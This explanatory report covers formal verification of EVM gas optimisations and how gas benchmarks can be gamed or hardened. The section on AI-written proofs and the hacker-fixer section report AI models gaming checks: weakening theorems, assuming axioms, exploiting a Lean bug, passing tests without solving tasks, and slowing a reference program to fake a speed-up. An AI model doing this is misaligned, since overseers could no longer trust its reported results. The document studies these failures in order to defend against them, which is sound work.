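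This second check rejects many candidates. When Nagele and Schett ran ebso on 2,743 blocks of code from gas-golf entries, it found 19 valid savings, but in 196 other blocks a candidate failed the full-size check. Ebso proved that 481 blocks were already optimal and ran out of time on 82%. On 61,217 blocks from the 2,500 most-called contracts on Ethereum, it found savings in 1.5% and ran out of time on 92%. The largest saving, at least 5,220 gas, came from a block that read a stored value and wrote it back unchanged.

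Working on short blocks makes ebso safe. It splits the code wherever execution can jump, so in the shop contract one block would end at the guard's conditional jump. Any replacement for that block has to leave the correct result of the comparison on the stack for every caller and owner, so ebso can't remove the guard. The same limit prevents it from restructuring a loop or combining storage writes from different blocks. ebso also skips instructions that write to memory or to the log.

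Anyone who uses ebso has to trust the solver and the formulas. *Formally Verified EVM Block-Optimizations*, by Albert, Genaim and colleagues, reduces what a user has to trust by proving such optimisations correct in Coq, a proof assistant that accepts a proof only if every step follows from the ones before. Their method is also limited to blocks without jumps.

### Comparing whole contracts

Checking whole contracts can cover larger changes. The security firm Certora describes one tool that does this, Concord, in *LEGO Grant Proposal*, an application for funding from the staking service Lido. Concord compares two compiled versions of a contract, treating their inputs as unknowns instead of trying particular values. It checks state changes, log entries and calls to other contracts, and if the versions differ, it produces an example that shows how.

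Certora proposes using Concord for compiler upgrades, where the source stays the same and only the bytecode changes, but the same comparison would suit gas optimisation. It would catch a deleted guard because it covers every possible caller. Certora promises exhaustive guarantees in the proposal but gives no results, and it was asking each sponsor for $50,000 at the time. Its existing prover also relies on approximations, for example in how it treats hash functions.

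Someone still has to decide what counts as a difference. Certora plans to do this in its second phase, by defining "the equivalence boundaries and observable behaviors" for each project. A strict comparison of storage would reject GasAgent's packed table of roles, but a looser one might accept the loss of the lookup functions.

*Foundational Refinement Proofs for EVM Bytecode, at the Price of Tokens* (Lazaropoulos and Paraskevopoulou, 2026) describes EquiVM, a system in which an AI agent writes a readable specification of a contract and then a machine-checked proof that the bytecode follows it. Agents completed proofs for 35 production contracts, including core parts of Uniswap and Compound. The nine proofs that the researchers measured in detail took 6 to 35 hours each. Repairing one proof after a change to the source took under two hours, compared with 18 for the original, so a developer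 could plausibly update the proof after each round of optimisation.

If a gas contest used EquiVM to check entries, though, it would leave two large gaps. EquiVM doesn't compare log entries, so an optimiser could delete all of them and save 1,006 gas for each typical entry. It also places no conditions on a call that runs out of gas no matter how much the caller supplies. An optimiser could therefore replace a rarely used function, such as an emergency withdrawal, with an endless loop, and the proof would still go through even though nobody could use the function. The loop takes about five bytes, so replacing a 300-byte function would save up to 64,000 gas at deployment.

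Neither omission matters much for EquiVM's purpose, which is to help people audit contracts that nobody has rewritten to beat a score. Lazaropoulos and Paraskevopoulou list both and describe adding log entries as engineering work.

### Solidus and its theorem

Proving the compiler correct makes it unnecessary to check contracts one at a time. Baek (2026), in *Verifying deployed bytecode against executable EVM semantics*, illustrates why the compiler matters with a July 2023 attack on several pools of the exchange Curve. The pools' source code correctly put the same lock on every function that moved money, so that nobody could enter one while another was running. But some versions of the Vyper compiler produced bytecode that gave each function a separate lock. An attacker could start a withdrawal, make a deposit before it finished, and receive tokens at the wrong rate.

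Paradigm's contest uses a compiler called Solidus, written in Lean, which is both a programming language and a proof assistant. Solidity's own compiler, solc, can translate source code into a simpler intermediate language, Yul, before it produces bytecode. Coglio and McCarthy (2025), in *A Formalization of the Yul Language and Some Verified Yul Code Transformations*, proved individual steps on Yul code correct. Solidus has a single theorem for the whole route from Yul to bytecode. In outline, if the compiler turns a Yul program $P$ into bytecode $B$, then for every input $x$, starting state $s$ and set of responses $w$ from other contracts,

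$$B(x, s, w) = P(x, s, w) \quad \text{or } B \text{ runs out of gas}$$

Paradigm's *Formally Verifying a Compiler Using Automated Research* states that nobody has built the part of Solidus that translates Solidity into Yul, although the contest page calls Solidus a "Solidity/Yul" compiler. For now solc does that translation, and the theorem doesn't cover it.

AI agents, mainly OpenAI's GPT-5.6, wrote Solidus in about 1,700 hours of running time, at a cost of roughly $150,000. Contestants may rewrite any stage of the compiler and any of the internal proofs, but Paradigm freezes everything that gives the result its meaning:

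- the statement of the theorem, since a contestant could otherwise replace it with something trivial;
- the formal models of Yul and the EVM, since a contestant who could redefine an opcode could prove almost any rewrite correct;
- the version of Lean;
- the code that runs the checks and counts the gas.

The proof then has to build, and Lean has to report that it depends on exactly three axioms, the standard ones of Lean's logic. This audit excludes unfinished proofs, because Lean records each `sorry`, the word that marks an unfinished step, as an extra axiom. It also excludes proofs that rely on claims the contestant has simply assumed, or on calculations that ran outside Lean's kernel, the small program that checks proofs. According to Paradigm's *Submit a record*, a separate machine with no internet access repeats all these checks before it measures the gas.

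No person has to review the contestants' code for correctness, which would be hard because a change to a compiler can affect every contract. Fuel's Sway compiler had an error that deleted a subtraction along with the check it contained. A compiler with that error would fail at this gate, because some calls that should have been cancelled would succeed in the compiled program.

### The records

Six entrants set 13 records between them, 12 of them within three days. The latest record on Paradigm's leaderboard is from 30 July 2026.

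| Record | Date (2026) | Total gas | Reduction from the row above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting compiler | 22 July | 90,698,381 | |
| 1 | 25 July | 88,787,921 | 2.1% |
| 2 | 25 July | 72,131,710 | 18.8% |
| 3 to 5 | 25 July | 69,969,499 | 3.0% |
| 6 to 10 | 26 July | 64,510,009 | 7.8% |
| 11 and 12 | 27 July | 60,876,276 | 5.6% |
| 13 | 30 July | 60,779,473 | 0.2% |

The total reduction is 33%, and more than half of it came with the second record. That is a large gain for changes that also had to keep a proof intact, but the starting compiler was wasteful, producing almost three times as much bytecode as solc on Paradigm's test programs. The leaderboard has no score for solc, so it doesn't show whether the best entry does as well as the compiler that developers use.

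### What the theorem leaves out

The contest rules call a submission that passes the gate "correct by construction" and call the theorem the only referee. Paradigm's essay is more cautious, warning that contestants will probably be able to exploit subtle gaps in the verification, either to game the score or to introduce undetected problems. Paradigm hasn't reported any record that did so, and says that finding such gaps is part of the contest's purpose.

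Gas is the largest omission. The score measures it for the private contracts and transactions, but the theorem sets no limit for any others. In a comparison of verified compilers, Baek notes that the Solidus theorem allows a program to run out of gas, so the endless loop that gets past EquiVM could in principle get past Solidus too. The private transactions would expose the loop only if one of them reached it. Less extremely, a compiler could make common operations use less gas and rare ones use much more. If another contract passes a fixed amount of gas to a rare operation, its calls could then fail.

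A proof can include gas. Baek studied WETH9, the contract that turns ether into a token and back, and proved how much gas a withdrawal by an ordinary account uses. For a holder who withdraws a balance of one unit, it is

$$21{,}204 + 13{,}940 - 4{,}800 = 30{,}344$$

where the terms are the transaction's fixed charge and data, the work of the contract, and the refund for clearing a storage slot. Baek also proved that the withdrawal succeeds if the sender allows at least 35,955 gas and meets some routine conditions. Over 30,000 blocks, all 3,748 comparable withdrawals on Ethereum used exactly the predicted amount. An endless loop could never satisfy a theorem of this kind. The drawback is that the formula depends on current gas prices, so a change like Glamsterdam may require a new proof.

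The Solidus theorem also ignores how a program arranges its memory, which is mostly harmless because the EVM discards memory when a call ends.

Solidus also rejects some programs. The EVM's stack holds at most 1,024 items, and the theorem rules out overflow. If the number of times a function calls itself depends on the input, Solidus can't calculate in advance how much stack space the program needs, so it produces no bytecode. Paradigm tells developers to write such functions as loops. Getting no bytecode is much better for a developer than getting a faulty contract, because the problem is obvious before deployment.

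A compiler's refusal to compile some programs is riskier in a contest. The theorem applies only to programs that the compiler accepts, so a compiler that rejected every program would satisfy it. If the scoring counted a rejected contract as using no gas, that compiler would also win. Paradigm relies on a hidden set of test programs to check that the compiler still accepts what it should. But a contestant could remove support for a language feature that the test programs don't use, which would make the remaining proof easier. Later contestants who built on that record would start without the feature.

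The theorem treats other contracts as a source of responses. Solidus models only the state of the contract it is compiling, and the proof shows that the two programs behave alike if they get the same response whenever they make the same call. Paradigm's agents spent days trying to prove equivalence for a detailed model of the outside world before people suggested this approach, which gives a stronger result that was easier to prove. But a real contract's response can depend on how much gas it receives, and an optimised caller may have a different amount left to pass on.

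A correct compiler also preserves faults in its input. If a programmer leaves the guard out of the shop contract, Solidus will compile the contract without it. It would have preserved the fault in Alkimiya's conversion to a narrower number, and it preserves any errors that solc makes while translating Solidity into Yul.

### Faults in the formal model

The proof is about models of Yul and the EVM, which may differ from Ethereum itself. Solidus uses a modified version of models by the engineering firm Nethermind. In Nethermind's *How We Formalized Ethereum Execution* (2026), the EVM model passes 22,330 of 22,332 official tests for Cancun, Ethereum's 2024 upgrade, and the correct result for the other two is unclear. This is strong evidence for the original EVM model. The evidence for the Yul model is much weaker, because no official tests exist and Nethermind wrote a small set by hand. The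 Yul model also left out several opcodes, including those that create contracts or inspect their code. Paradigm may have filled some of these gaps, but Baek found no official test results for the modified version.

A fault in the models could even help a contestant. On Ethereum, shifting a 256-bit number by 256 places or more gives zero. Suppose the models used only the last eight bits of the shift distance, so that a shift by 256 places left the number unchanged. Now take a program that cuts the distance down to its last eight bits before shifting:

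| | Shift distance | Result in the faulty models | Result on Ethereum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original program | 256, cut to 0 | number unchanged | number unchanged |
| Without the cut | 256 | number unchanged | zero |

In the models the cut makes no difference, so a contestant could prove that the compiler may delete it, saving 6 gas each time. But on Ethereum the optimised program would give wrong answers for long shifts. Nobody has reported this fault, but Nethermind's two models share the code for instructions that work the same way in both languages. A mistake in the shared code would affect both sides of the theorem equally, so the proof wouldn't reveal it.

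### Hunting for faults in a specification

Paradigm runs a second contest, the Spec Hunt, to find faults of this kind in a different model. The model, solidity-lean, is a formal description of how Solidity programs behave, and Paradigm wants to use it for the unbuilt first half of Solidus. Contestants look for a program on which solidity-lean and the real compiler disagree. Paradigm's *About the Spec Hunt Challenge* describes the procedure:

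1. A contestant submits a Solidity file with a note of which function to call and with what arguments.
2. The contest software makes that call itself, both in solidity-lean and on an EVM running solc's bytecode.
3. It compares whether the call succeeded, what it returned or what error it gave, the log entries and the storage. Gas doesn't count.
4. If the results differ, an AI agent looks for the cause, corrects the model and awards a point.

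The fourth step prevents contestants from scoring repeatedly from the same fault. One fault can produce disagreements in thousands of similar programs, but none of them work as entries once the agent has corrected it. The contest also disqualifies entries that exploit the testing software instead of the model.

The top ten entrants on the leaderboard in Paradigm's *Break the Formal Semantics* have 252 credited findings between them, from 944 attempts. In some findings the model rejects a program that solc accepts, and in others it gives a wrong answer. The leaderboard doesn't give totals for each kind, but the latest verdict for seven of the ten was a wrong answer, so wrong answers can't be rare.

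The theorem that the gas contest uses starts from Yul and doesn't involve solidity-lean, so none of the 252 is a known fault in it. But the 252 show how many errors a formal model can contain when AI agents write it and no official specification exists to compare it with. If Paradigm had frozen solidity-lean before the hunt and based a gas contest on it, contestants could have exploited any wrong answer that allowed a gas saving.

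The specification is therefore also a proxy, but a much better one than a list of test calls. A contestant can exploit a missing test with any input that nobody tried, but can exploit a specification only where it omits or misstates a requirement and the resulting wrong behaviour also uses less gas and passes the private tests. Each correction to the specification also applies to every program at once, whereas a new test may catch only one trick.

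The Spec Hunt uses solc 0.8.35 as its standard of correctness, so it cannot detect bugs in that compiler. If the compiler has a bug, a model that describes Solidity as its designers intended will count as wrong, and the agent will change it to match the compiler's behaviour. Shastry's 25 compiler bugs make this a realistic concern. The contest also excludes inline assembly and anything that depends on gas, both of which are common in heavily optimised contracts.

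### When AI agents write the proofs

Proof checkers are now a common source of rewards for AI models, and several projects have caught models gaming them. According to *Scaling Lean Theorem Proving for Real-World Code Verification* (2026), the simplest tricks are weakening the theorem, leaving a step unfinished, and assuming the conclusion as an axiom. That project locks the theorem statement, allows only approved axioms, and has a separate agent write each statement before the prover sees it. *Vero* (2026), a benchmark for verified software, uses similar locks.

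Locking only the theorem isn't enough. *LongCat-Flash-Prover* (2026) describes training a model with a checker that compared the final theorem with the original but let the model edit everything around it. The model became good at writing fake proofs that passed. The developers then wrote a program to inspect the structure of each proof file, and training with this stricter check suppressed the cheating.

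A model can also exploit a bug in the proof assistant. *Reward-Oracle MCTS for Formal Theorem Proving* (2026) says that DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B found one in Lean 4.9.0. A command that searches for a missing step sometimes failed to mark the step as unfinished, so invalid proofs compiled.

In other cases the proof is valid but the specification is too weak. *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026) describes a model that learned to write programs for a verifier to check. One task asked for the area of a farm, but its specification contained a helper function that calculated the answer. The model called the helper and could collect the full reward. A related problem arose in *QED* (2026), a system for proving mathematical results. Models quietly changed the question, for instance by strengthening an assumption, and then proved the easier version.

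Solidus's rules deal with most of these tricks:

| Trick | Does the gate stop it? |
|---|---|
| Weakening the theorem | Yes, because its statement is frozen |
| Changing the definitions behind the theorem | Yes, if the frozen files include all of them |
| Unfinished steps and invented axioms | Yes, as long as Lean reports axioms correctly |
| Exploiting an error in Lean | Not reliably, and a frozen version keeps its errors |
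| Exploiting a gap in the specification | No |

Solidus's audit (third row) uses the Lean command `#print axioms`, which Baek found can miss axioms when a proof imports certain definitions from another file. Nobody has shown that a Solidus contestant could exploit this. In Baek's own project, a separate program examines every definition for axioms, and Lean's kernel rechecks the whole compiled library.

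While building Solidus, Paradigm found that the agents needed the most supervision in deciding what to prove. The specification had to change as the work went on, and somebody had to judge which changes were acceptable. Paradigm writes that leaving that judgement to agents "tends to result in drift or reward-hacking", but its essay gives no examples.

Baek reached a similar conclusion after agents had written proofs about eight deployed contracts in 15 days. The proofs were valid, but at least two of the statements they proved were badly wrong. One assumed that certain system contracts contained no byte that looked like a call instruction. A real system contract has such bytes in its data, so the statement didn't apply to Ethereum. The other, about a Uniswap trading pool, could use the token balance from the end of a withdrawal where the contract used the balance from the start. In Baek's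 example, the contract pays out 3,000 tokens and the faulty version calculates 750. Baek describes these as errors of meaning and doesn't suggest that the agents were cheating.

Baek corrected both but found no satisfactory way to rule out others. Reading the statements helped, but Baek followed the definitions only a few levels down and sometimes relied on agents to explain them. Paradigm reports that no human read any of Solidus's code, though people decided which changes to the specification to accept, presumably from the agents' descriptions. A contestant who reads the frozen files closely may therefore understand the theorem better than the people who set the contest.

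## Benchmark rules that make a gas score harder to game

A rewritten contract that is proven correct may still save less gas on the calls people make than on the calls used to score it. Whoever runs a gas benchmark therefore still has to decide who can see the scoring calls, how often contestants can test against them, and whether anything besides gas counts towards the score.

### Hiding the inputs

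Entrants in the Solidus contest can practise on a public set of example contracts, but they can't access the machine that holds the contracts and transactions used for scoring. Paradigm allows each account three scoring runs a day. Each run returns only the total gas, not the gas for individual contracts, and an entry takes the record only if it lowers the total by at least 0.1%.

The 0.1% threshold is about 60,800 gas at the latest record. Entries are public and anyone may build on them, so without a threshold a rival could take the record by cutting a few gas from somebody else's work. The threshold doesn't have to filter out lucky measurements, because gas readings contain no noise. The drawback is that a real saving of 0.05% doesn't count until its finder can combine it with another.

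A contestant can still learn a lot about the private contracts from a single total. Suppose they want to know how many contain a loop and how many call other contracts. They take a compiler whose total is already known and make it add one unreachable byte to every contract with a loop and 100 to every contract that calls another. The contracts behave as before, so the correctness theorem still holds. At about 216 gas per byte, a rise of 151,416 gas means 701 extra bytes. If fewer than 100 contracts contain loops, then seven call other contracts and one has a loop. No entrant is known to have done this, but Paradigm doesn't state in the published rules that it withholds totals that miss the record.

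A contestant can also fit a compiler to the suite without trying to learn what the suite contains. Compilers make many arbitrary choices, such as which of two branches to put first, and each choice helps some contracts slightly and harms others. A contestant who tries both versions of every choice and keeps the better-scoring one fits the compiler to the private contracts, but part of the gain in score will disappear on other contracts.

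### The Ladder mechanism

Machine-learning competitions have the same problem. Contestants typically predict hidden labels, such as whether people will like a photo, and a public leaderboard shows the share they got right. Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, describe how to climb such a leaderboard while knowing nothing about the photos:

1. Submit many random lists of yes-or-no answers. Each gets about half right, but some do slightly better by luck.
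2. Keep the lists that scored above half.
3. For each photo, submit the answer that most of the kept lists give.

Each kept list is right slightly more often than chance, and the vote combines these small advantages. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (Zheng, 2015) simulated a version of this attack on 1,000 hidden labels. Within 1,000 submissions, the score rose from 50% to 80%, although the same method would get only half of any new labels right.

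Blum and Hardt's remedy, the Ladder, shows a new score only if it beats the contestant's previous best by a set margin $\eta$. If $s_t$ is the error of submission $t$ on the hidden data, and lower is better, the leaderboard shows

$$R_t = \begin{cases} s_t \text{ rounded to a multiple of } \eta & \text{if } s_t < R_{t-1} - \eta \\ R_{t-1} & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

An entry's error lies between 0 and 1, so with a margin of 0.01 the displayed error can change only about 100 times, however many entries the contestant submits. With $k$ submissions and $n$ hidden labels, an ordinary leaderboard can be wrong by an amount that grows like $\sqrt{k/n}$. Blum and Hardt prove that for the Ladder this amount grows no faster than $(\log(kn)/n)^{1/3}$, so a thousand times more submissions would barely increase it.

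They also recalculated the leaderboard of a real photo competition, with 1,785 submissions from 200 teams, using a version of the Ladder that sets its margin automatically. The top ten changed only slightly, which suggests that the Ladder does little harm to honest contestants. The result is weaker evidence that the Ladder prevents overfitting, because hardly anyone had overfitted in that competition. Zheng later showed that this version is open to another attack, in which each submission swaps a single pair of answers.

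Paradigm's 0.1% threshold resembles the Ladder's margin, but it only decides who takes the record. If the contest also withheld every total that didn't beat the contestant's own best by 0.1%, the padding trick would fail, because a padded compiler always scores worse. A contestant could get round this by starting with a heavily padded compiler and removing the padding one group of contracts at a time. Even then, a contestant who started from the original compiler's score would see at most about 400 new totals before reaching the current record. A 1% margin would cut that to about 40, but it would also have rejected four of the 13 records so far.

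The margin also limits how finely a contest can rank its entrants. Zheng estimates that an accuracy of 0.1 requires about 1,000 hidden labels and an accuracy of 0.01 about a million. At that rate, 0.001 would require about a billion. If the fixed charge of 21,000 gas per transaction counts towards Paradigm's total, the private suite has fewer than 2,900 transactions. Zheng's figures are for worst-case attacks on yes-or-no predictions and leave out constant factors, so they don't apply directly to gas. They still suggest that a record won by 0.1% or 0.2% is weak evidence that the new compiler is better on other contracts.

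Limits per account also fail when one person has several accounts. In Paradigm's contest, someone with ten accounts gets 30 runs a day. Under the Ladder, using eight accounts instead of one doubles Zheng's bound on the error, and opening a new account for every submission would avoid the Ladder altogether.

### What secrecy costs and what it misses

Nobody outside Paradigm can rescore a record, so outsiders would have trouble finding out if the scoring software had a fault or the private suite consisted mostly of one kind of contract. SPEC's benchmark has the opposite problem, since anyone can repeat a result but Intel could fit its compiler to the programs.

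Gao, Pan and colleagues (2026) use both public and hidden tests in *CANN Bench*, which scores AI-written programs for Huawei's processors. Each task has 20 public test cases and 80 hidden ones, all of which count towards the score. Outsiders can reproduce the public part using the published specifications, reference programs and baseline times. A much better result on the public cases than on the hidden ones would also be a sign that a program had been tailored to the public cases. The leaderboard had not opened when they described it, so there is no evidence yet of how well this works.

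A gas contest could publish a hash of its private suite at the start of a season and the suite itself at the end. Anyone could then check the results and confirm that the organisers hadn't changed the suite. The organisers would need a new suite for every season, and scores from different seasons wouldn't be comparable.

Hidden inputs catch only some gaming. In *EVILGENIE*, Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld (2025) gave coding agents difficult programming problems with test files that the agents could read and edit, and held back up to ten tests per problem. On the 145 clearly worded problems, seven of Claude Code's programs passed the visible tests without properly solving the problem. The hidden tests caught four. The other three used a shortcut that also worked on the hidden tests, because those came from the same poorly chosen set. The hidden tests also failed two honest attempts, which is right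 for scoring correctness but means that failing a hidden test doesn't prove cheating.

A private suite therefore has to differ from the public one in the same ways that real use differs from it. *SolContractEval* (Ye, Chen and colleagues, 2025) replays up to 1,000 past transactions for each of 124 deployed contracts and compares the execution results, log entries and stored data with those of the original contract. It doesn't measure gas, but a gas benchmark that replayed transactions would get its mix of calls from actual users instead of the organisers' guesses.

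Using past transactions has drawbacks too. They are public, so contestants can look them up. Ye and colleagues use the first 1,000, which may not resemble later use. Ordinary users also rarely attack a contract, so their transactions may not reveal security flaws.

### Scoring more than gas

A benchmark can combine gas with other properties in a weighted sum, set a minimum standard for each property, or report each one separately.

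The shop contract shows how a weighted sum can go wrong. Suppose a benchmark gives half the weight to gas, a quarter to ordinary tests and a quarter to ten security checks. The version that uses the least gas gets 100 points for gas, and the others get proportionally fewer. A version without the owner's guard fails only one of the ten checks, the one in which a stranger tries to change the price.

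| | With the guard | Without the guard |
|---|---|---|
| Gas per call | 28,346 | 26,224 |
| Gas points | 92.5 | 100 |
| Ordinary tests passed | 100% | 100% |
| Security checks passed | 100% | 90% |
| **Weighted sum** | **96.3** | **97.5** |
| Meets a minimum of all ten checks | Yes | No |

The contract that lets anyone change the price wins under the weighted sum but fails the minimum standard. Giving security the same weight as gas would fix this case. But if the benchmark then grew to 100 security checks, the insecure contract would lose only one point instead of ten for the missing guard, and it would win again. Adding checks to a minimum standard makes it stricter, instead of making each check matter less as it does in a weighted sum.

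*CANN Bench* mixes the two methods. A program that doesn't compile scores zero. For one that does, with $n$ test cases, the score is

$$100\left[0.2 + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} c_i\,(0.3 + 0.5\,v_i)\right]$$

where $c_i$ is 1 if the answer to case $i$ is right and 0 if it is wrong, and $v_i$ is the speed score for that case. A wrong answer therefore earns nothing for speed. But if $v_i$ runs from 0 to 1, a program that gets 90% of cases right at full speed scores 92, and one that gets every case right at half the speed score gets 75. That may be acceptable for comparing AI agents as they learn to write such programs, but it would be a bad way to choose a contract that holds money.

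*SmartEval* scores generated contracts with a weighted sum: 35% for business logic, 25% for completeness, 15% for variables, 15% for correct state transitions, and 10% for code quality. A contract that gets no points for state transitions can still score 85 out of 100. The benchmark reports security separately from this sum, so at least good code quality can't make up for a vulnerability.

Minimum standards also have drawbacks. Automatic scanners sometimes raise false alarms, and a minimum standard then disqualifies a sound contract, where a weighted sum would only deduct a few points. Minimum standards also give no credit for exceeding them, so developers have no reason to make a contract more readable than the rules require. They work best for properties where a single failure is unacceptable and the test is reliable.

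### What separate reporting shows

*SolEval* reports gas, correctness and vulnerabilities side by side for functions that language models wrote for real projects. Its vulnerability rate counts the functions in which the scanner Slither finds a high-risk problem with high confidence. These are some of its results, for models that are now well behind current ones:

| Model | First attempts that passed the tests | Gas compared with the originals | Vulnerability rate |
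|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 7.2% | −9,964 | 34.0% |
| GPT-4o | 13.0% | −9,640 | 21.5% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 21.7% | −7,525 | 26.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 2.1% | −3,472 | 10.6% |
| CodeLlama-7B | 5.2% | +18,267 | 25.0% |

GPT-4o-mini saved the most gas but also had the highest vulnerability rate, which a ranking by gas alone would have hidden. GPT-4o saved almost as much gas with a much lower vulnerability rate, so the table doesn't show that saving gas has to make code less secure.

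The gas column should be read with caution because *SolEval* is inconsistent about what a negative number means. Its formula subtracts the new function's gas from the original's, so a negative number should mean that the new function uses more. In its discussion, however, *SolEval* treats the most negative number as the best, and the table above does the same. On that reading, the results contradict the claim in the paper's introduction that the 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model's contracts use the least gas.

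Several of the same researchers later measured gas differently on the same benchmark. *A Preference-Driven Methodology for High-Quality Solidity Code Generation* (Peng, Yin and colleagues, 2025) counts the share of problems for which at least one of five attempts passes the tests and uses less gas than the original. A model can no longer do well on gas by solving only a few problems. DeepSeek-V3 now comes first with 7.1%, and GPT-4o-mini scores only 2.4%. *SolEval*'s gas totals had left out the many problems that GPT-4o-mini couldn't solve.

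Peng and colleagues also trained a small model to prefer code that is both secure and low in gas. For each pair of a preferred and a rejected solution, they add a bonus to the training objective:

$$R = \alpha\,(\text{gas}_{\text{rejected}} - \text{gas}_{\text{preferred}}) + \beta\,(\text{safe}_{\text{preferred}} - \text{safe}_{\text{rejected}})$$

Both weights are 1 and "safe" is either 0 or 1, so saving 2 gas counts for more than removing a vulnerability, unless the training code rescales the gas figures. The printed formula also depends only on the pair, not the model, so adding it to the objective wouldn't change what the model learns. The reported improvement, from 16.7% to 66.7% of problems solved within five attempts, more likely comes from the choice of training examples.

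In one of their examples, two scores improve together because the code does less. The untrained model wrote a token transfer that notifies the recipient if it is a contract. Peng and colleagues call this notification a security risk, although the code updates both balances before sending it, which is the usual precaution. The trained model left the notification out. Its version uses less gas and looks safer in a security scan, but a recipient that relies on the notification will no longer work properly. The common token standard doesn't require the notification, so whether this is an improvement depends on what the developer asked for.

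Reporting each measure separately lets readers weigh a small loss of readability against a large gas saving. It doesn't suit a contest that needs a single winner, and readers can still look at only one column. Many contests would do better to require correctness and security, rank the remaining entries by gas, and publish readability and code size alongside the ranking.

### Pricing a side effect

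A benchmark can penalise some side effects in the score instead of banning them. The Solidus contest, for example, penalises code size by including deployment gas in its score.

Unlike a size limit, a score penalty for each byte lets the best length vary between contracts. If the rules instead allowed up to 10,000 bytes, code size wouldn't affect the score within that limit, so contestants would tend to fill the space even if each extra byte saved almost no gas. A very good optimisation that needed 10,001 bytes would be disqualified.

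A penalty for code size is right only for a particular number of calls and a particular gas schedule. It also fails when the harm is sudden, as when one more byte makes a contract too long to deploy. For contracts meant for Ethereum's main network, a benchmark should penalise size below the network's limit and reject any contract above it.

A benchmark can also discourage contestants from moving work into other transactions by counting the gas those transactions use. If a token project makes recipients collect their own tokens, the score can include the gas for their transactions as well as the project's. The benchmark's designers then have to estimate how many people will collect, and the score still leaves out any work done off the chain.

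Security is a poor candidate for pricing, because a missing check may cost nothing for years and then lose everything in the contract.

### Attacking the benchmark before release

Organisers usually repair a benchmark after somebody has exploited it. Zhong, Segal and colleagues (2026), in *Hardening Agent Benchmarks with Adversarial Hacker-Fixer Loops*, tried to find the exploits first. They asked three AI models to pass 1,968 tasks from five benchmarks of command-line work without solving them. The models succeeded on 323 (16%) without seeing the code that checks the answers.

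Zhong and colleagues then used three agents to repair the checks:

1. An attacking agent tries to get full marks without doing the task. It can read the checking code, which makes it more dangerous than an ordinary contestant.
2. A repairing agent changes the checking code to block whatever the attacker found.
3. A solving agent attempts the task honestly. If it fails, the repair is undone.

The loop repeats until the attacker finds nothing new or the budget runs out. When many tasks share the same checking code, fixing it for one task can protect the others.

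| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| KernelBench: attacks using known exploits | 62% | 0% |
| KernelBench: attacks without hints | 76% | 0% |
| KernelBench: honest solutions accepted | 98% | 98% |
| Terminal Bench: attacks using known exploits | 50% | 39% |
| Terminal Bench: attacks without hints | 39% | 17% |
| Terminal Bench: honest solutions accepted | 76% | 65% |

Gemini 3.1 Pro produced the attacks in this table and the weaker Gemini 3 Flash built the defences, so a benchmark's organisers may not need a model as good as the contestants'.

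The KernelBench result has two limitations. To save time, Zhong and colleagues replaced the solving agent with one fixed solution. That solution didn't use a standard function for loading custom GPU code, so nothing stopped the repairing agent from blocking the function. The final version of the benchmark rejected every honest solution by Gemini 3.1 Pro until the researchers had the agent relax the overly strict rules. They also counted an attack as successful only if it produced an apparent speed-up of at least 12 times, so the 0% success rate doesn't rule out smaller false gains.

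On Terminal Bench, a set of varied command-line tasks, the loop helped less and the repaired checks rejected more honest work. Some tasks can't be repaired. For example, one requires the agent to overwrite a file several times before deleting it, but the test environment provides no way to distinguish this from just deleting the file.

A gas benchmark could use the same loop. The attacker would try to lower the gas score by removing behaviour, and the solver would submit known good optimisations, including packed storage, to check that the tests still accept them. In one KernelBench exploit, the attacking agent slowed down the reference program instead of speeding up its own, and reported a speed-up of 93,862 times. A benchmark that reports the percentage of gas saved could be gamed the same way, so it needs to measure the original contract somewhere the contestant's code can't affect it.

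Attacking the checking code won't reveal errors in the answer key. EVMbench, which OpenAI released with Paradigm in February 2026, tests whether AI agents can find, repair and exploit 120 vulnerabilities in smart contracts. Within two weeks, the security firm OpenZeppelin (2026) had examined part of it and concluded that at least four vulnerabilities rated high severity don't exist. One supposed attack relies on a subtraction wrapping round to a huge number, but the contract's version of Solidity cancels the call instead.

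A security standard built on such an item would penalise a sound contract or push its developer to add a needless second check that uses gas. Four items make up 3.3% of the benchmark, so errors in them could change the order of systems with similar scores, but not of systems whose scores are far apart. OpenZeppelin has an interest in the outcome because it sells audits and is developing its own AI security tools, but it explains each case in enough detail for others to check.

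OpenZeppelin also points out that most of the vulnerabilities come from public audits in 2024 and 2025, which were probably in the leading models' training data. It recommends using newer or unpublished vulnerabilities, requiring a working attack for each one, setting up a dispute process, and having experts review the items before release. A gas benchmark built from well-known contracts has a similar weakness, because a model may have memorised a published version that uses less gas.

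### Matching rules to failures

None of these rules covers every way of gaming a gas score, so a benchmark needs several of them.

| Failure | Rule that addresses it | What the rule misses |
|---|---|---|
| The contract leaves out behaviour | Require a proof or an equivalence check | Anything the specification omits |
| The contract is less secure | Set a minimum standard | Attacks that no check covers |
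| The code is harder to read | Report readability separately | Readers who look only at gas |
| The optimiser fits the scored inputs | Keep a private suite | Shortcuts that also work on the private inputs |
| Repeated scoring reveals the suite | Limit runs and withhold small improvements | People with several accounts |
| The calls don't resemble real use | Replay past transactions | Attacks and changes in use |
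| The code grows too long | Charge for each byte | Wrong prices and hard size limits |
| Other people do the work later | Count their gas too | Work done off the chain |
| Gas falls but computing time doesn't | Measure running time as well | Differences between clients and machines |
| The contestant alters the measurement | Score on a separate machine | Faults in the scoring software |
| The benchmark itself has errors | Attack and audit it before release | Errors that nobody finds |
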